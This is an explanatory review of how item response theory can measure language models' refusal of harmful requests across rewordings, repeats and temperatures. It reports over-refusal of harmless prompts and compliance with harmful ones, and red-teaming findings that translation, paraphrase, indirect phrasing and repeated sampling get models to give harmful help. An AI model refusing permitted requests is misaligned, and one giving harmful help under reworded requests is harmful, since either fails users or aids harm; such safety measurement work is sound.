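# Measuring how reliably language models refuse reworded harmful requests with item response theory

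## What does a refusal rate measure, and what does item response theory add?

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for dangerous help, for instance with weapons, fraud or attacks on computer systems. But a model may still refuse a request in one wording and fulfil it in another. To measure how well a model refuses, developers, academics and government institutes send it a list of harmful requests and calculate the percentage it refuses.

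Item response theory (IRT) is a branch of statistics used in many standardized school and admissions tests. An IRT model estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on one scale. In 2026, several research groups applied IRT to refusal tests, treating language models as the test-takers and harmful requests as the questions.

### The usual test

A refusal test needs a dataset of harmful requests, a procedure for collecting the model's responses, and a judge that labels each response as safe or harmful. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examined each of these in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* and found noise in all of them. The commonly used datasets are small, typically 100 to 500 requests, and researchers often cut them further, in some papers to 40 or 50, to save computing costs.

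The judge may be a person, a classifier trained for the job or another language model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on up to 192 models. The five benchmarks that test refusal of harmful requests came with four kinds of judge between them. The simplest, used for the 520 requests of AdvBench, is a program that searches the response for particular strings of text. The team collected one response per model and request at temperature zero, a setting at which a model picks its most probable next word, so its responses vary little between attempts.

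Once responses are judged, their grades are averaged, as on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Two language models grade each response on a five-point scale. HELM averages their grades, then averages over requests to get a score for each dataset, and finally combines five datasets into one number. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the leaderboard in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. They needed a yes or no for each response, so they counted only a perfect grade from both judges as a pass. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the average pass rate across models was then 0.67. A more lenient cut-off could only have raised that figure, even with the same responses.

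For a model that gives harmful help on 75 of 150 requests, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the underlying rate, which is wide enough to hide many of the differences people want to detect. The calculation treats the model as deterministic and the requests as random draws from a larger population, so the interval accounts for chance in which requests were chosen but not in how they were worded.

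A different problem arises when the rate is near 100%. On three of the four HELM datasets that plausibly test refusal, Stewart and colleagues found that models passed 92% to 94% of the requests on average, and that hardly any request caused more than a few models to fail. Such a dataset may still separate weak models from one another, but it can hardly rank the strong ones.

### Refusal, harmful compliance and over-refusal

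A refusal is different from a safe response, even though people speak of "refusal rates". A model can open with a refusal and still show *harmful compliance*, which means giving the harmful help asked for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, on requests about illegal drugs, the model tended to decline the explicit request and then give related practical details. A judge that searched for apologetic phrases would pass such a response. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading failed many of them, including some that discouraged drug use.

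A response can also count as safe without being a refusal. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved from training flat refusals towards training what it calls safe completions, in which the model may answer as long as the answer stays within safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accordingly reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions break no safety policy. A polite partial answer can count towards this rate. Anthropic's equivalent is the harmless response rate, the share of prompts on which the response did not facilitate the harm.

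A third quantity, *over-refusal*, is the refusal of harmless requests, such as the well-known test question of how to pop a balloon by stabbing it. Over-refusal matters when interpreting a refusal rate because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, treats over-refusal as contamination of the measurement, because a general reluctance to discuss sensitive subjects raises the score even if the model is no better at recognising harm. Beyer and colleagues complain that research on attacks and defences often leaves over-refusal out, even though measuring it takes only one response per prompt.

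Large developers report refusal statistics for their models. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful and harmless prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Through the API, with no standing instructions from the developer, the model's harmless response rate on harmful prompts was 94.67% and its over-refusal rate on harmless prompts was 0%. On the consumer website, where such instructions precede every conversation, the rates were 99.53% and 0.34%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 uses the same two measures. The gap between the two settings is larger than the gaps between successive Claude models, so any refusal statistic has to be read as describing a model together with its instructions. OpenAI adds that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare scores across system cards.

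From here on, we say a model "refuses" when the judge finds no harmful compliance in its response. Measuring over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless requests and a separate score.

### Models, requests, phrasings and repeats

A complete record of a refusal test would have one row per response, labeled by model, request, phrasing and repeat. A *request* is one harmful thing that somebody asks for, however they word it. A *phrasing* is one wording of a request, and the *canonical phrasing* is the wording printed in the benchmark. *Repeats* are several responses sampled from the same model to the same phrasing. Here is an invented fragment for one model, with 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one.

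| Model | Request | Phrasing | Repeat | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | canonical | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | canonical | 2 | 1 |
| A | 1 | reworded | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | reworded | 2 | 1 |
| A | 2 | canonical | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | reworded | 1 | 1 |

The usual test collects only the first and fifth rows, and model A scores 100%. This percentage is calculated for each model by averaging over requests. It doesn't measure how refusals vary across phrasings or repeats, because the test uses one phrasing of each request and collects one response to it. The obvious reason for this is the number of responses needed. For the 400 requests of HarmBench, the usual test takes 400 responses per model, whereas 20 phrasings with five repeats each would take 40,000.

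Testing other phrasings seems to matter more than repeating the same one, at least at temperature zero. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that five rounds of resampling the canonical phrasing found no new failures in 370 requests, while 5–13% of the requests that were safe in canonical form were unsafe in at least one other form. Repeats still add some information. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried some of their models a second time and noticed that a commercial service did not exactly reproduce its earlier responses. The variation should be larger at the higher temperatures that many products use.

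When a request can be phrased in different ways, "how reliably does this model refuse?" becomes several questions, each with its own answer. Answering any of them requires a *phrasing distribution*, a defined population of wordings from which the tester samples.

A hypothetical model P refuses nine in ten phrasings of every request. Another, model Q, refuses every phrasing of nine requests in ten and complies with every phrasing of the rest. Both have an *average refusal* of 90% over the phrasing distribution, and a test with one phrasing per request would give both about that score.

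Model Q and Model P differ in their *consistency within a request*. Given two random phrasings of the same request, Model Q responds the same way to both every time, while Model P does so 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Consistency is useful to know because it determines how well a single prompt represents the whole request. But it does not measure safety, since a model that complied with every request would be perfectly consistent.

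The two models differ most in *refusal on the worst phrasings*. If someone tries 20 random phrasings of each request, Model Q refuses all 20 for 90% of requests, while Model P does so for only about 12% (0.9²⁰).

The average refusal rate is useful for estimating how much harmful help a model gives in ordinary use, provided the tested phrasings resemble what users write. Someone worried about a determined person with time to try again will care about the worst phrasings. It is an easy mistake to compare the two measures. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter shows that if each attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If each attempt works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is about 98%. The chapter cites work by Chouldechova and colleagues in which resampling alone, at a high temperature,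 produced harmful responses from Llama 2 7B Chat on 83% of requests within 50 tries. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in its tests with adaptive attackers by reporting the success rate as a function of the number of attempts n, and it gives the model credit only if it avoids unsafe help in all n.

### The two-parameter logistic model

Stewart and colleagues divide the use of any test score into data, claim and warrant. Here, the data are the passes and failures, and the claim is that a higher-scoring model refuses harmful requests more consistently. The warrant is the justification for inferring the claim from the data, and a bare percentage comes with no written warrant. In an IRT model, the warrant is an equation, which can turn out to be wrong.

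The equation in most of the work on refusal is the two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL:

P(refuse) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number x into a probability. It gives 50% at x = 0 and approaches 100% for large positive x and 0% for large negative x.

θ belongs to the language model under test. It is the model's *refusal robustness*, its estimated position on a scale of readiness to refuse harmful requests. Nobody observes θ directly; researchers infer it from the pattern of responses.

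b belongs to the request and is its *difficulty*: the robustness at which a model refuses the request half the time. A higher b means a request that is harder to refuse, so that even fairly robust models tend to comply. The word can mislead at first, because a "difficult" request here is one that easily gets harmful help out of a model.

a also belongs to the request. It is the *discrimination*, which sets how sharply the request separates more robust models from less robust ones.

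Suppose a model has θ = 1 and two requests both have difficulty b = 0. If the first request has a = 2, the model refuses it with probability σ(2), or 88%. If the second has a = 0.5, the probability is σ(0.5), or 62%. Repeating the calculation at other values of θ shows how the discrimination a affects the probability of refusal.

| Robustness θ | Refusal when b = 0, a = 2 | Refusal when b = 0, a = 0.5 |
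|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 62% |
| 2 | 98% | 73% |

Refusing the high-discrimination request is decent evidence that a model is fairly robust, but refusing the other request is weak evidence, because models of every kind both refuse it and comply with it fairly often. A simple refusal rate counts the two refusals equally.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 5 to every θ and every b would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fix the scale by assuming that θ follows a standard normal distribution, so θ = 1 means roughly one standard deviation above the average of the models in the study. Because θ is relative to those models, θ = 1 does not mean that a model is safe, and the same model could have a θ of 1 among last year's models and −1 among this year's.

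To fit a 2PL, researchers arrange the labels in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each request, then use a computer to find the values of θ, a and b that make the observed grid most probable. The formula would be simpler if all requests shared one discrimination, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested that restriction on their eight benchmarks and rejected it on every one. Within each benchmark, the estimated discriminations differed by roughly a factor of ten.

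The grid has only two of the four indices, model and prompt. Fonseca Rivera, Stewart and Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, all fitted the 2PL to one label per model and prompt. None of these fits includes a term for phrasing or for repeat. A later section explains how to add them.

### Comparing models that answered different requests

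A refusal rate depends on which requests were on the list. If two models were given different lists, the difference between their rates could come from the models' robustness, the lists' difficulty, or both.

Suppose one list contains easy requests with b = −2 and another contains hard requests with b = 1, all with a = 1. A model at θ = 0 refuses 88% of the easy list, and a more robust model at θ = 1 refuses 50% of the hard list. The weaker model therefore has the higher refusal rate. If we know the difficulties, we can solve the formula for θ, which gives 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. This ranks the models correctly even though they were given no requests in common.

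Examination boards rely on this when they give candidates different questions, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues name it as the advantage of θ over a pass rate. It also allows what the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter calls an item bank, a large stock of requests with known a and b. Testers can draw a new selection from the bank each time and still score new models on the old scale.

Comparing models that answered different lists of requests works only if the item response model fits. The difficulties of both lists must be on a common scale, which in practice means that enough models have answered requests from both. The a and b of a request must also be the same for every model. If a request is unusually hard for one developer's models and unusually easy for another's, no single b describes it, and a model's θ will depend on whether its list included that request. If readiness to refuse is several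 traits, θ may measure different traits on a list of fraud requests and a list of weapons requests.

Comparable estimates can also differ greatly in precision. For a model at θ = 1, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.2 from a hundred of the hard requests above and about 0.47 from a hundred of the easy ones. The error is larger with the easy requests because the model refuses nearly all of them, so each further refusal adds little information about θ.

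The logistic curve stretches out small differences in safety scores near 100%, whether or not the data can support them. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the 2PL to a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues on which 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95. The estimates of θ for those 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and models with scores as close as 0.957 and 0.999 could be almost five units apart. Some of this spread is real information. But these scores correspond to about 43 and 1 harmful responses in 1,000, and at the top of the range one changed label would move θ a long way.

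When every model has answered every request, IRT changes the ranking very little. On each of the six benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues studied, the rank correlation between θ and the plain safety score was at least 0.97. A tester who has every response and wants only a ranking could do without the 2PL. It is useful when some responses are missing, when some requests are much more informative about a model than others, or when the tester wants a predicted probability for a response that nobody has collected yet.

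### What "calibrated" means

Psychometricians call a test question calibrated once they have estimated its a and b. In the following sections, "calibrated" has its meaning from forecasting, which has two requirements.

The fitted model's predicted probabilities should match observed frequencies on data not used to fit it. Among unseen responses with a predicted 80% chance of refusal, about 80% should be refusals. Across many estimates, about 95% of the 95% intervals should contain the true value. If only 70% do, the intervals are overconfident, even if the point estimates are accurate.

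Stewart and colleagues tested their HarmBench models by hiding a fifth of the responses and predicting them from a fit to the rest, using five different splits. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and with log-loss, which is similar but penalizes confident mistakes more severely. Lower is better for both. The overall pass rate was 0.67, so predicting 67% for every model and every request would give a Brier score of about 0.22. The 2PL with a single θ per model reached 0.156, and a version with a third parameter for each request, which allows a minimum chance of refusal however low θ is, reached 0.096. The plain 2PL therefore left much unexplained on these data. However, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, with other models and other fitting choices, found that the third parameter improved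 a standard index of fit on only one of their eight benchmarks.

Both scores reward sharpness as well as calibration, so neither measures calibration alone. The forecaster who always answers "67%" is well calibrated overall but doesn't distinguish between models or requests. A direct check of calibration sorts the predictions into bands and compares the predictions in each band with how often the predicted outcome occurred.

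To test whether the fitted model can predict responses to a new phrasing, one to which no language model in the data has responded, the evaluator has to hold back whole phrasings, or whole requests with all their phrasings. Hiding scattered cells of the grid is not enough, because the fitted model has still been fitted to other responses from the same language model and to other models' responses to the same prompt. With whole phrasings held back, the evaluator can check whether the intervals for refusal rates cover the observed rates, allowing for sampling error in those rates. Intervals for θ can't be checked this way because θ can't be observed, however much testing is done. Their coverage can be counted directly only in simulations where the researcher chose the true value.

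## How much does refusal change when the same request is reworded?

Adding a term for phrasing to the 2PL is only worthwhile if refusal varies between phrasings by more than chance. SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark from 2024, included reworded versions of its requests, and models complied with some kinds of rewording more often than with the originals. But such experiments tend to test one kind of rewording at a time, which makes it hard to tell whether that kind is especially dangerous or whether any rewording would have exposed new failures.

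### 370 requests in five forms

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, from August 2026, compares five versions of each of 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. The requests cover physical harm, computer abuse, fraud and violent crime. The five versions are the canonical phrasing, a paraphrase produced by machine translation into a distant language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question.

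The researchers prepared all 1,850 prompts in advance and sent identical text to five models: DeepSeek-V3, two from OpenAI (GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini) and two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash). Some earlier experiments asked the model under test to translate or rephrase the request and then respond to it, which makes a model that rephrases badly or refuses to rephrase look safer than it is. To avoid refusals while preparing the prompts, the researchers used translation software and a rule-based program for three of the four rewordings. DeepSeek-V3, one of the five models under test, wrote the fourth kind, indirect questions. All models ran at temperature 0, and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled every response.

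Rewording had little effect on average. Across the five models, mean harmful compliance was 12.4% for the canonical phrasing and between about 8% and 12.5% for the other forms. The researchers also ran a McNemar test for each model and rewording, which compares how many responses changed from safe to harmful with how many changed from harmful to safe. The two counts should be about equal if the rewording makes no difference on average. After correction for multiple testing, 6 of the 20 tests were significant, and in five of those the rewording reduced harmful compliance. The exception was the Chinese translation with GPT-4o-mini, where 24 responses changed from safe to harmful and 2 changed from harmful to safe.

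The 14 non-significant results are only weak evidence of no effect. In the median test, 26 requests changed label, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if about 78% of the changes go in the same direction.

The averages also hide changes that cancel out. The table below shows the percentage of the 370 requests on which each model showed harmful compliance. The last column is calculated from each model's five rates, assuming that failures in different forms are independent.

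| Model | Canonical phrasing | Worst single form | At least one of five forms | At least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 58 |

Every model failed more requests when a failure in any of the five forms counted than it did in its worst single form. The difference ranged from 3.3 points for GPT-4o-mini to 12.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Trying more forms can never reduce the number of requests that fail at least once, so the size of this difference is more informative than its direction. Depending on the model, 5–13% of all 370 requests got a safe response in the canonical phrasing but a harmful one in another form. As a share of only the requests that got a safe response in the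 canonical phrasing, this is about 6% to 15%.

With five attempts, a model also has more chances to fail at random. To measure this effect, the researchers sent the canonical phrasing of each request five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 worded its responses differently in 98% of the repeats, but neither model switched from a safe response to a harmful one on any of the 370 requests. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of such switches has an upper bound of 1%. Resampling therefore can't account for the new failures in these two models, which affected 9.2% and 6.2% of requests. The researchers didn't run the check on the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap.

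Testing one of the five forms, picked at random, would have exposed on average 53% of the requests that failed in any form. Testing three would have exposed 85%. The five forms weren't a random sample of possible phrasings, so we can't infer from these figures how many phrasings are enough in general. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones.

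### Failures overlap across phrasings

GPT-4o's rates of harmful compliance in the five forms were 5.4%, 7.0%, 6.2%, 4.3% and 6.2%. If failures in different forms were independent, GPT-4o would be safe in all five forms for 0.946 × 0.930 × 0.938 × 0.957 × 0.938, or 74%, of requests, and would fail at least once on the other 26%. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, it would fail at least once on only 7.0%, the same as in its worst form. The actual figure was 12.4%, closer to complete overlap than to independence. The same is true of every other model in the table except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is about halfway between the two.

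The simplest explanation is that some requests are harder to refuse than others, whatever the wording. The difficulty b in the 2PL represents this. Part of the overlap could also be an artefact of the translation software, which was the same for three of the four rewordings.

Failures are concentrated on the same requests, so a tester learns less about a model's overall robustness from 20 phrasings of one request than from one phrasing each of 20 requests. For the same reason, we will overestimate how many requests fail at least once if we use the average failure rate over all requests as p in the formula for K repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^K.

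*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) also provides evidence of overlap, but it starts with requests that a model was known to fulfil. The researchers took 50 confirmed failures for each of four small open-weight models, and a language model wrote 19 close variants of each: ten paraphrases, two translations and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. The models refused only 18% to 40% of the original prompts and variants combined. So once a model had fulfilled a harmful request, a small change of wording usually didn't make it refuse. However, the researchers deliberately chose each model's most serious failures, and borderline failures would probably be less persistent.

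### The harmful form depends on the request and the model

The overlap is incomplete because the forms that models fail to refuse vary from request to request. The form that produces the most harmful compliance also differs between models, even though they all received the same text. Translating the requests into Chinese raised harmful compliance from 7.6% to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 14.9% to 7.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied most often with the paraphrases. For the two Gemini models, no rewording produced more harmful compliance on average than the canonical phrasing.

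Refusal rates alone would have been misleading here. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the canonical requests and only 58.6% of the Chinese ones, but its harmful compliance roughly halved in Chinese. Presumably more of its Chinese responses were vague or evasive without being refusals. Some might also have become harmful had they been longer, since the researchers cut off every response at 256 tokens, or fewer than 200 English words.

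Refusal varied more than harmful compliance did. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused some wordings but not others for 38.6% of requests. The figure was 29.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and 15–18% for the two GPT models.

No form was the most harmful for every request and every model. The effect of rewording depends on the combination of request, form and model, so testers can't rely on a single form or add a fixed correction to scores from the canonical phrasing. A statistical model has to let the phrasings of each request differ in difficulty, and it may also have to let the same phrasing affect language models differently.

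### Paraphrasing short requests and long prompts

In a much larger experiment from October 2026, paraphrasing short requests made most models slightly safer. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, turned 200 HarmBench requests into templates with blanks for the specific harmful terms. For each request, they used a main template and two paraphrases in each of 60 languages, and filled each version with up to five sets of terms. They sent the resulting prompts, about 174,000, to seven open-weight models.

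Six of the seven models had a lower pooled rate of harmful compliance on the paraphrases than on the main templates. The largest drop was from 15.0% to 11.8%, for Apertus-70B. For five models, including the one whose rate was not lower, the difference was less than one percentage point.

Neuwinger and colleagues also compared how often the paraphrases and the main template failed for each request in each language. By this comparison, the paraphrases looked worse for four models, better for one and about the same for two. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the paraphrases failed more often in 3,351 cases and less often in 2,795, even though their pooled failure rate was lower. The researchers explain that a few cases with many failures dominate the pooled rate, while the case-by-case comparison gives each case equal weight.

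The count can also make paraphrases look worse when they make no difference. Each main template has two paraphrases, so a typical case compares ten paraphrased prompts with five main ones. If failures are rare and equally likely for every prompt, a single failure is twice as likely to be among the ten paraphrased ones. The pooled rates don't have this problem, so they are the better guide to the average effect.

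The results were different for 500 prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix, in 44 languages, where paraphrases raised the pooled rate of harmful compliance for all seven models, by between 0.06 and 3.7 points. Neuwinger and colleagues think the likely reason is the format of the prompts. A HarmBench request is one direct sentence, and a paraphrase mostly restates it. A WildGuardMix prompt is a long adversarial text that surrounds the request with a framing, and a paraphrase changes the framing too. If the framing helps make a model comply, changing it can affect compliance more than restating a direct request does.

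This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by putting the same requests into both formats. The two datasets also differ in their mix of harms, since sexual content makes up a large part of WildGuardMix but little of HarmBench. If the explanation is right, the spread among phrasings depends on the kind of prompt, and an estimate of that spread from one-sentence requests may be too low for longer ones.

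Apertus-70B gave harmful responses to 2.2% of the HarmBench templates with every set of terms, compared with the 0.02% expected if failures were independent across sets. But 83% of its harmful responses came from templates that failed with only some sets. Different terms can change what a prompt asks for, so this is evidence about closely related requests as much as about phrasings of one request.

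Rewording can also have a large average effect. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) prepared 647 requests in three versions that differed in how explicitly they stated the aim. The share of requests that one model fulfilled at least once in eight attempts ranged from 1.9% to 52.6% across the versions. Karne varied explicitness on purpose, whereas a translation program has no systematic tendency to make requests more or less explicit. The average effect of rewording therefore depends on the phrasing distribution.

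### Harmless requests

Rewording can also make models refuse harmless requests that they otherwise answer, so its effect is not only to make them less safe. The canonical-prompt study applied the same rewordings to 250 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous. The share of prompts that a model answered in the canonical phrasing but refused in at least one other form was 6% for each of the two GPT models, 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 18% for DeepSeek-V3.

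This is similar to the 5–13% of harmful requests that changed in the dangerous direction, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 it is larger. Rewording seems to make a model's decisions less predictable in general. The comparison is loose, because the harmless and harmful prompts were about different subjects and the check with five repeats covered only harmful requests. But it suggests that measuring over-refusal with one phrasing per request has the same problem as measuring refusal that way.

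Changing even one word can affect whether a model refuses. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that models refused and replaced one influential word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Eight models answered each rewritten prompt ten times. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Some fall might have been likely anyway, since the researchers had selected prompts that the models refused. But when they replaced an unimportant word instead, refusal changed by at most 2 points.

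Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied clusters of paraphrased harmless requests. They sampled 2,000 requests from existing over-refusal datasets, generated five variants of each, and filtered the variants for similarity and harmlessness. They sent the prompts to nine models at temperature 0 and searched the responses for typical refusal phrases.

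The paper's main result is that a model's refusal rate doesn't predict its "confusion rate". Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of the prompts, but Mistral's confusion rate was 40.9% and Qwen's was 0.4%. Two Llama 2 models refused about 60% of the prompts and had confusion rates near 50%.

To calculate the confusion rate, a program compares each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted prompts. It scores how much the refused prompt differs from them in its word representations, the probabilities the model assigns to its words, and how predictable the text is overall. The confusion rate is the share of refusals that score at least 0.75.

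The confusion rate is an awkward measure of how much rewording changes refusal. The five neighbours can come from anywhere in the dataset, so a "confused" refusal need not involve two paraphrases of the same request. A high score also means that the refused prompt differs more from its neighbours in these respects, so the model might have had some basis for treating it differently. It would be more useful to know how often a model gave mixed responses within a cluster. The confusion rate doesn't measure this, but the clusters are well suited to finding out.

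### Random seeds and temperature

A model's response can also change even when the wording stays the same. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured this with 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench in their canonical phrasings. Each of four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to every request 20 times, with five random seeds (numbers that start the sequence of random choices) at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as refusal, partial help or compliance.

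Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. When the temperature was fixed at 1.0 and only the seed varied, the share was 13–24%. At temperature 0, it was still 5–12%.

The last range is hard to reconcile with the finding that GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 had no new failures when they received canonical phrasings five times. Some of the difference comes from the labels, because Larsen counted changes from refusal to partial help, which a test with two labels might not detect. When he merged partial help with refusal, the average share of requests whose labels changed over all 20 responses fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

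Some of the variation in labels comes from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which ran at its default temperature of 1.0 and so was slightly random. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge still labelled nine of these sets inconsistently. At least nine of that model's 81 label changes at temperature 0 were therefore judging errors.

The choice of requests probably matters as well. Larsen's set included 112 requests related to copyright, and 89% of them were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. The canonical-prompt study had no copyright category. The remaining difference in results may reflect a real difference between the models, so the zero found for two models may not apply to others.

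Larsen also found that, within each model, requests with higher compliance rates were less stable. The 2PL would predict this for models that refuse most requests. If a phrasing has harm probability p (the chance that one sampled response is harmful), two repeats will get different labels with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 2% when p is 0.01 and 50% when p is 0.5. Since p is near 0.5 when θ is close to b, labels should change most often for requests whose b is near the model's θ.

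Higher temperatures made responses less consistent but did not make the models more compliant on average. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, though Larsen suspects that some responses had become too incoherent to be useful. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of five repeats 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. For a model like this at temperature 0, a tester loses little by collecting one response per phrasing. At temperature 1.0, two phrasings can easily get different labels by chance, so a tester needs repeated responses to each to tell whether the wording caused the difference.

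## How can one request with many phrasings be modelled as a single test item?

Educational testers faced a version of this problem long before anyone tested language models. Candidates memorise exam questions and pass them on, so exam boards need a steady supply of new ones, and writing them one at a time is slow. In *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, Sommer and Arendasy (2025) review the usual remedy, which is to generate many variants of one question with a computer program. For example, an arithmetic problem might keep its structure while the names and objects change. Psychometricians call such variants *clones*, and a set of them an *item family*.

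Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden (2011), in *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation*, distinguish two kinds of feature in a generated question. *Radicals* are supposed to determine how hard the question is, for example whether a statistics problem requires Bayes' rule. *Incidentals*, such as the story around the problem, only make the questions look different. In these terms, a harmful request and its phrasings form a *request family*, in which the harmful thing asked for is the radical and the wording is an incidental.

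Some features of wording may be radicals, though. In Karne's experiment, how explicitly a prompt stated its aim had a large effect on compliance. A tester who finds such an effect can keep explicitness constant, or record it for every phrasing and estimate its effect separately. The remaining differences between phrasings are then closer to the unsystematic variation that Geerlings and colleagues attribute to incidentals.

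### Identical, unrelated or related

Suppose a tester has sent 20 phrasings of one request to several language models. The simplest approach is to treat the phrasings as identical, pool all the labels, and estimate one difficulty and one discrimination. These estimates will be misleading if some phrasings are harder to refuse than others. The tester could instead treat the phrasings as unrelated and estimate a separate difficulty and discrimination for each. This allows for any differences between phrasings, but each estimate is then based on only a few labels, and the tester has no basis for predicting how the models would respond to a new phrasing.

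A compromise is to give each phrasing its own difficulty and assume that the difficulties of all the phrasings of a request come from one distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution is the *phrasing spread*, s.

The standard deviation of difficulty across a request's phrasings, s, determines how much the estimate for one phrasing depends on the others. Suppose the labels for one phrasing, taken alone, put its difficulty 2 units above the request's average, with a standard error of 1. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution, the best estimate multiplies those 2 units by s²/(s² + 1²). With s = 1, the phrasing is probably about 1 unit harder than average. The estimate shrinks to 0.17 with s = 0.3 and rises to 1.8 with s = 3. Increasing s therefore moves the analysis from treating the phrasings as identical in difficulty towards treating them as unrelated. The analyst can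 estimate s from the data instead of choosing it in advance.

In *Random Item IRT Models*, De Boeck (2008) gives two reasons for treating questions as random draws. First, generating a question amounts to drawing one from the population of questions the generator could have produced. Second, a probability distribution is a sensible way to express uncertainty about a question's difficulty before any data arrive. He traces the approach to psycholinguists worried about the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", the mistake of generalising from a sample of words to the whole language without allowing for the chance involved in picking those words. People make the same mistake when they read a refusal rate on canonical phrasings as the rate for all wordings.

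If the generator defines the population, the spread s depends on both the request and the distribution of phrasings. A translation program that starts from the canonical phrasing might give a request a small spread, while real users' wordings might give it a much larger one.

Even clones that designers meant to be equivalent can differ a good deal. Zorowitz, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, tested 64 visual puzzles with six clones each. In each puzzle, the solver picks the missing shape in a three-by-three grid. Clones of a puzzle have the same number of shapes per cell and the same number of rules, but they differ in the shapes used and in how the designers created the wrong answers. The analysis covered 1,501 adults who each tried 16 puzzles, giving about 62 responses per clone.

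Accuracy varied by about 20 percentage points depending on how the wrong answers were created. After Zorowitz and colleagues accounted for this and other known features, the remaining differences between clones still made up 35.1% of the variance in difficulty. Two clones of one puzzle with the same kind of wrong answers differed in difficulty by 0.7 on average on the logit scale (the scale of the number inside σ). If a solver has a 50% chance of working out the answer and otherwise has a one-in-four chance of guessing it, switching to a clone that is 0.7 easier raises the success rate from about 63% to 75%.

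The clones seemed to differ less in discrimination than in difficulty. A model that let discrimination vary between clones predicted held-back items no better than one that didn't. This is weaker evidence than the result for difficulty, because the gap between the two models was small and, in simulations, the method recovered discriminations less accurately than difficulties.

Puzzles solved by people differ greatly from harmful requests sent to language models. But paraphrases are designed less carefully than these clones, so it would be optimistic to assume s = 0 for paraphrases without checking.

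### The item-cloning model

Glas and van der Linden (2003), in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, built related draws into an item response model with two levels. On the lower level, each clone has a difficulty b, a discrimination a and a guessing parameter c. A person of ability θ answers it correctly with probability

c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

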